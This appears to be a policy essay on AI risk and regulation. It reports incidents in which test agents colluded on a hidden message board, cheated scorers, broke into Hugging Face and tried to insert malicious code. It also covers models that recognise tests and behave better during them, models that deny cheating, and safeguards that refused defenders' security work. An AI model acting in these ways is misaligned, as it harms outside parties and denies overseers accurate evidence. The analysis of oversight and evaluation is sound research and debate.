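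Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no safe test can fully reproduce a situation in which the AI could win. Lessons from weaker systems can still be useful, though, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, as one participant in the discussion remarked. The dispute is therefore about how much of what people learn from weak systems still holds for strong ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

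In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They were most often trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

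The investigators looked at only one week in July, but OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), covers the months before. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, and by the end of that month an internal team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden use of the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of either. They accidentally erased the message board while repairing the system, then restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board within days.

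Small failures came before the large one, and OpenAI had about six weeks to act on them. Its own alarms led it to investigate the attack only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In July the company was already monitoring many of its training runs, but not these tests.

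Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had never agreed to the experiment. The agents obtained some of its private data and the credentials for its messaging system. According to Fortune (2026), the company's defenders first asked Anthropic's models for help, but the models refused much of the work because of their safeguards. The defenders then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that restrictions on AI can leave defenders without the tools they need.

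The mistake also disrupted OpenAI's own work. The company called the incident a "warning shot", paused some of its training and moved staff to safety and security work. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors all such tests of its strongest models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

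The incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that risks will come mainly from the use of AI products rather than their development. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model behind most of the attack. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a model that does harm before it has any customers.

OpenAI's investigation also weakens the claim that laboratories never look for causes. It found that cheating and unauthorised messaging had become more common during training, and that the agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This explanation is much less exact than the worn wire in Apollo 1, but engineers could act on it, and they are now training models to stop safely when a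 task can't be done.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants laboratories to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Public accident reports helped make aviation safer, though officials had to overcome the industry's resistance before they could publish them. METR has begun its own public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something.

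### When a model recognises a test

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

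Here too, the agents faced tasks with no apparent solution, this time because someone had set the tasks up incorrectly. Two organisations thus found the same contributing cause within weeks of each other, which suggests that lessons from one incident can help to prevent others. But AISI told Cyber Daily that the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had found no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models. Sabotage is a different kind of misbehaviour, so the results don't conflict, but the good result in April gave no warning of what happened in July.

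In October, AISI published a study of the causes. When researchers repeated the scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, but they may also behave better because they recognise the test.

Suppose an older model never recognises a test and attacks in 10% of runs. A newer one recognises 80% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 20% of all other runs. Evaluators will see the newer model attack in only 4% of test runs, so it will look less than half as dangerous as the older one, although it is twice as dangerous in real use.

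Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would fail their test 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test 90% of the time and behave well whenever it did, a pass would lower the chance only to about 9%.

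Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may attack more freely if it treats the target as imaginary. This doesn't seem to explain Mythos 5's attacks, which were no less frequent when it was told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so its ability to identify the harm was not enough to prevent the attacks.

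Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that models would learn to tell tests from reality. AISI's results don't prove that the newer models hide anything, since a model can mention a test without behaving differently because of it. But if tests become less reliable, people will depend more on what they learn from real use. Supporters of the discovery argument would expect that, but any danger the tests missed would then first appear where it could do real harm.

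### Do customers reward the safer model?

Customers can push laboratories towards safer models only if the laboratories are able to make them. Cheating seems to depend on choices that developers can change. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, but CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat and that the researchers blamed training methods. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that competition will make models safer, but less reassuring about how much damage each case could do. Stealing data from another company is much worse than looking up an answer, and OpenAI says that cheating has become more complex as its models have become more capable.

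Customers have a selfish reason to avoid models that cheat. A firm that pays an agent to repair its software loses money if the agent only makes the software look repaired. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also cheating at a task they couldn't complete honestly. A laboratory that makes its models more honest to please customers may therefore protect outsiders too, which is the best reason to think that the market can reduce some of the harm to them. However, customers also pay for persistence, and agents that refused to give up were part of the problem in July.

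Buyers can reward safety only if they can compare it. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that frontier laboratories consistently publish their results on tests of ability but not on most safety tests. Asking the models themselves doesn't help much. CyberScoop reports that in AISI's study of cheating, models did not admit that they were cheating, and fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong when a user challenged them. In July, Hugging Face had a good reason to switch from a model with strict safeguards to one that would do the work, but customers with worse reasons can also switch.

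Narayanan and Kapoor find better evidence in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and later closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety. They think safety partly explains why some companies did better than others. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so customers' choices don't fully explain the outcome. People can also see who caused a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about what harm the products do and competition has not made companies put safety first.

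Decentralised repair has a good record in computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could briefly bring down leading shopping sites. The defence came from developers rewarding people who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at repairing software, not from restricting access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws were free to everyone, but defenders could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Google has since added language models to its own versions of these tools, which helps it find flaws in open-source software.

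Wildavsky would have recognised this as resilience. The rewards also fit Kirzner's account of markets, because they let anyone who notices an error profit from it. But many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put them at real risk. This kind of repair also depends on faults being easy to fix once found. Nobody can yet find and rewrite the part of a model that makes it attack strangers, as programmers can with a faulty line of code.

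### Which harms give warning

The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests criteria for judging whether an incident would change policy. Among other things, the incident should happen early enough to act on, be sudden enough for people to notice, and be traceable to AI. Another criterion is whether it would turn people against AI development. That matters to the authors, who want that development halted, but the discovery argument requires only that people learn the right lesson.

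Everyday mistakes by AI agents give useful warning because they are frequent and limited, and the customer usually knows which product made them. Cyberattacks are similar, and victims can recover from most of them. In 2021, before capable AI agents existed, criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, and the resulting fuel shortages made the danger obvious to millions of Americans. But cyberattacks may get worse so gradually that people come to accept them.

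An epidemic started with AI's help would be sudden and impossible to ignore, but people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, and an engineered virus might carry no sign of how its maker designed it. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer to conceal them. There might be no smaller disaster first, and a would-be attacker whose virus didn't work would probably tell nobody. The warning would have to come from tests of what a model can do.

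Loss of control may or may not come with warning. The agents of July 2026 gave plenty of warning because they were careless and left messages that investigators could read. A more capable system might give none if it recognised tests and expected a better opportunity later.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for tasks where mistakes matter. Rapid adoption without proper testing would count against their view, as would more serious incidents inside laboratories before a product exists. The strongest evidence against it would be a model that passed its tests and worked well for years while concealing an aim that it later acted on.

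It is harder to say what would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. In the *A non-review* discussion, someone who shared their concern asked for models that almost never fail safety tests, delete a customer's code or lie in their reasoning. A complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works would also have helped. Probably neither would have changed this person's overall view. Another participant worried that researchers would mistake lower failure rates for progress. That worry is more serious when models can recognise that they are being tested.

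Successful predictions would be better evidence. Researchers could study existing models, publish a forecast of how the next generation will misbehave, and then check it. In 2026 both OpenAI and AISI were taken by surprise. If such forecasts proved accurate for several generations, including for behaviour nobody had seen before, there would be good reason to think that lessons from weak systems carry over to stronger ones.

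## Rules that limit catastrophe while allowing experiment

Nobody can yet reliably forecast how the next generation of AI models will misbehave, so anyone writing rules now has only partial knowledge. One response is to restrict only experiments whose failure could cause ruin and leave the rest free. Taleb and colleagues recommend roughly this, and Wildavsky made an exception for dangers from which society could not recover. Under such a policy, anyone could sell an AI agent that answers customers' emails, and courts would deal with its mistakes. A laboratory would need permission to train a model much stronger than any existing one, or to let that model design its successor.

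Restricting only dangerous experiments gives up very little of what Hayek and Kirzner defended, but someone has to decide which experiments are dangerous. Legislators tend to use size thresholds, which soon go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024 that covered only models costing over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model whose final base training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is quicker than passing a new law but gives officials more power.

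It helps to compare these rules by what the regulator has to know, what happens if the regulator is wrong, and which experiments the rules prevent.

### Disclosure and outside audits

Disclosure rules are the least demanding for regulators, because companies tell them about the dangers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Biden administration also proposed a federal reporting rule, but the government abandoned it after President Trump took office. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. If such a rule proves useless, companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork, but the rule will have prevented hardly any experiments.

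Outside audits go further than a company's own reports, which may be wrong. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, moves the industry toward such audits. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to those of Anthropic, which has begun to have outside evaluators work inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Such arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them if it disliked its auditor's findings.

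Audits can't prevent a disaster unless somebody acts on them. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages, but the tests continued. An auditor might have understood the messages better, but would still have needed someone with the authority to stop the tests.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds a similar weakness in a proposed framework that requires a test before release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the test but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre were understaffed, models could therefore be released before testing was finished. But without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up harmless models for years, as the FDA did with generic drugs. A reasonable compromise would be to extend the deadline only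 when the evaluators name a specific danger they have found.

### Private regulators that compete

Kirzner complains that officials have no profits and losses to guide them. Another possible remedy is to make regulators compete, as Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose one of these regulators and pay for its services. A regulator that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous models would win customers, so the rules would improve through trial and error.

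Winter and Bullock support the basic idea, including state bills to set up "independent verification organizations". They point out that the proposal still depends on a government office that can license good private regulators and remove bad ones. The office needs to know much less about AI than a direct regulator would, but it must be able to judge the quality of private regulators.

The licensing office can judge regulators on frequent harms by counting them. If one regulator's clients have twice as many data leaks as another's, the office can investigate or withdraw the licence. Counting doesn't work for disasters, because they are too rare. Over ten years, a regulator whose clients together carry a 1% annual risk of disaster would usually have the same clean record as one that had cut the risk to 0.01%, and AI companies would have an incentive to choose the more lenient one. Banks had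 a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

The office could instead test the regulators, for example by giving each a model with a hidden fault and seeing who finds it. This would catch lazy regulators, but not those who miss a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Regulatory markets therefore look promising for the ordinary failures of AI products, but less so for the experiments that most need restricting.

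### Preparing now and restricting later

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They assume that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody knows how. They also assume that its military uses will eventually force governments to get involved, and that building a competent agency takes years. If they are right, a government that waited for proof of danger before hiring anyone would act late, and probably clumsily.

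Most of their proposals concern information and staff. They would protect employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, whereas California's law gives special protection only to those whose job is to manage catastrophic risks. They would also set security standards for laboratories and pay more for experts. They consider even the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute far too small, though it is about ten times that of its American counterpart. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI, and adds that no single laboratory should decide how fast the technology advances.

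In principle, Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on this, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That goes too far, because bad programmes would compete with good ones for the few people who understand frontier models. But the sums under discussion are tiny compared with what even cautious estimates of the risk would justify, and if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the public will mainly have lost money.

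Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company over a contract negotiation. Their remaining proposals would increase a government's knowledge much more than its control.

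The strategy is weakest on when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock want to defer restrictions because regulations are hard to repeal, which is a good reason to avoid detailed rules for products that don't exist yet. But nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous model's weights. If officials restrict irreversible experiments like this only once the danger is clear, they will act too late when the first clear sign is the disaster itself.

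Winter and Bullock mention one tool that would help, a rule written in advance by legislators that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For instance, a law could require a developer to get permission before training a stronger model once evaluators find that its current model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. Until then, the rule would place no burden on developers. The regulator would have to recognise the event, which is easier than predicting when it will happen, though a model that detected the test might hide the ability.

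### Amodei's plan

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would restrict much more, but only for companies at or near the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable, arguing that AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, summarises the five parts of the plan:

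- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed private testers would examine models, with the power to block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside laboratories with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A laboratory would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
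- Above certain levels of capability, a laboratory could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period fits the intermediate position best. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. In the version Anthropic has adopted, staff can still use the new model for safety research. Such a wait can also allow a laboratory to sell the model, so customers could discover its uses and ordinary faults in the meantime. If the danger does not exist, the laboratory loses a few weeks of faster research.

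*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a similar rule with a delay of perhaps nine months. It notes that people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, because on their view the rule would hardly slow anything down. Enforcement would be harder, because an auditor would have to distinguish safety research from work that makes the next model more capable. An engineer who asks a model to fix some code could be doing either, and a lot of work does both.

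Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14 days. The company may lengthen this, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic also postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. A delay can therefore be useful, though these problems were mostly faults in computer systems rather than in a model's aims.

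In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days absurdly little. Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop, and writes that the new figure is more like slowing to 85.

A rough calculation supports the complaint. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, but the actual delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that ratio held, even a complete ban on AI help during the waits would delay progress by only about 7 days in every 14, or six weeks altogether. Waits of 60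 to 90 days would delay it by six to nine months. The delay would be longer if later models sped up research more, but engineers could keep using the previous model, which would shorten it.

Others think the plan restricts too much. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic, and Sacks's charge of regulatory capture best fits the power to block training. Using that power would also require the most knowledge, because an official would have to judge whether a model's safety had kept up with its abilities, and there is no agreed way to measure either. If the official is too strict, society loses the model and everything people would have learned from it.

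### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator could try to limit the risk itself. Once the government has had time to prepare, the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the existential risk each company creates at around 1% a month. Independent assessors with access to the company would estimate the risk. The company could then choose the cheapest way to stay below the cap, perhaps a slower but safer design. The proposal's weakness is that the estimates would be judgments. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

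Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the danger below such a ceiling without falling too far behind a rival. The model covers a period that begins when AI can do all of a laboratory's programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory gives half of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The chance of catastrophe per month is

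(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model at its present level of capability, k is the danger of each further step, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the danger. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more time, so people live with each model for longer. A slowdown therefore makes people safer only if they learn something during it, or get through the dangerous later stages faster afterwards. In one of Gan's examples, where safety research achieves nothing, rules that hold back research for the whole period raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

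Gan sets the ceiling at 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. The last model's danger, before any safety knowledge, is 57 times the ceiling, and reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so it needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows.

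But the regulator doesn't know how productive safety research will be. If its productivity is less than 57% of Gan's main estimate, 30 months is not enough, and the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

Gan then describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. The laboratory does only safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes only an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the estimate, Gan can't say whether any policy would work. The table compares this policy with two less demanding ones.

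| Policy | Productivity needed to keep the ceiling | Risk at the estimated productivity | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | – | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% |

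If safety research is only 69% as productive as estimated, the strictest policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The 75% is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which offered it only "for the sake of example", along with a guess that regulation could reduce it to 40%. Gan used that guess to estimate how productive safety research is, so the results depend on both figures and are not evidence for either.

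Gan notes that other forecasts are much lower than 75% and shows that the productivity needed stays the same if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. By the same formulas, a full-speed risk of 10% would fall to about 0.6%. A reader who doubts the 75% figure can still learn from the model how the ceiling, the deadline and productivity constrain each other.

The monthly ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. A 4.9% risk of catastrophe each month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe overall, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policies do much better because they stay far below the ceiling most of the time. A legislator who wanted to limit the total risk would do better to cap it directly.

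Someone who accepts the discovery argument should worry most about what the strictest policy does to customers, who would get nothing for two and a half years. The five-year loss is only 13% because AI services in the model become far more valuable later. During those two and a half years, nobody outside the laboratory would learn anything from using its models. Gan assumes that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, and gives the example of what a laboratory learns from models already in use. He still counts this learning under the strictest policy, even while there are no customers. If that half stopped, the productivity needed would rise from 69% to about 85% of the estimate.

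The timing of a pause matters too. The AI Futures Project would save most of the delay for late in the period, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is better because what people learn during it protects them from every later model. Waiting becomes clearly worthwhile only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also go out of date. For example, if productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a one-year pause is after about nine months. Starting then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting at once.

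### Foreign rivals

All of these rules would apply in only one or a few countries. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the long-term danger, since authoritarian states would keep developing it. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous those states' AI would be and how likely those states are to overtake the democracies.

Suppose the leading country's AI carries a 10% risk of ruin if developed at full speed, or 4% if a limit makes its laboratories take another year. A rival's AI carries a 20% risk, and only the first country to reach this level creates the danger. If the rival has a 20% chance of overtaking during the extra year, the total risk with the limit is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20%, or 7.2%, which is lower than the 10% risk without it. The limit increases the total risk if the chance of being overtaken exceeds 37.5%. But if the rival's AI carries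 a risk of 10% or less, the limit can't increase the total risk, however likely the rival is to overtake.

Each country that reaches this level may instead add its own danger. The rival's 20% risk then remains with or without the limit, and the limit lowers the combined risk from 28% to about 23%. This modest improvement could disappear if a leader that reached this level sooner would have used its AI to protect everyone from the rival's AI.

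A domestic limit may also slow China down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but thinks much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. If American laboratories slowed down, China would have less to copy, so the group expects it would need longer than four to eight months to catch up. The group also argues that these laboratories could not stop a determined government from stealing their models. If the laboratories used the delay to improve security, their lead might grow.

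A limit is more likely to move an experiment elsewhere if it is cheap and needs little equipment. A laboratory can't quickly move a giant data centre abroad, but a customer can download a foreign model in an afternoon, as Hugging Face's defenders did when American models refused to help them. Keeping a model off the US market because a test shows it can help people make pathogens only delays access to that capability until a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model. That delay is still valuable if governments use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

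Some rules don't use up any of the lead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving computing power from customer services to safety research while capability research continues as before, so that every new model still arrives on its original date. In Gan's scenario, if customers give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months, mostly early on, a starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and a starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. A year's delay reduces the risk much more in the same scenario, but a government that fears being overtaken could start by moving computing power.

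An international agreement could provide much more time than the year or so available to one country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips, so governments would have a strong reason to join until they could make such chips themselves. Amodei also wants tight controls on chip exports to China alongside cooperation on safety, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes Amodei's year-long dispute with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over China and open-source AI. However, countries in an agreement might build up large amounts of unused computing power and race ahead if it collapsed.

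The AI Futures Project proposes that, without an agreement, the US should speed up again if China is about to overtake it. To follow this plan, the government would need to know how far behind China was, but a laboratory can keep its best model secret.
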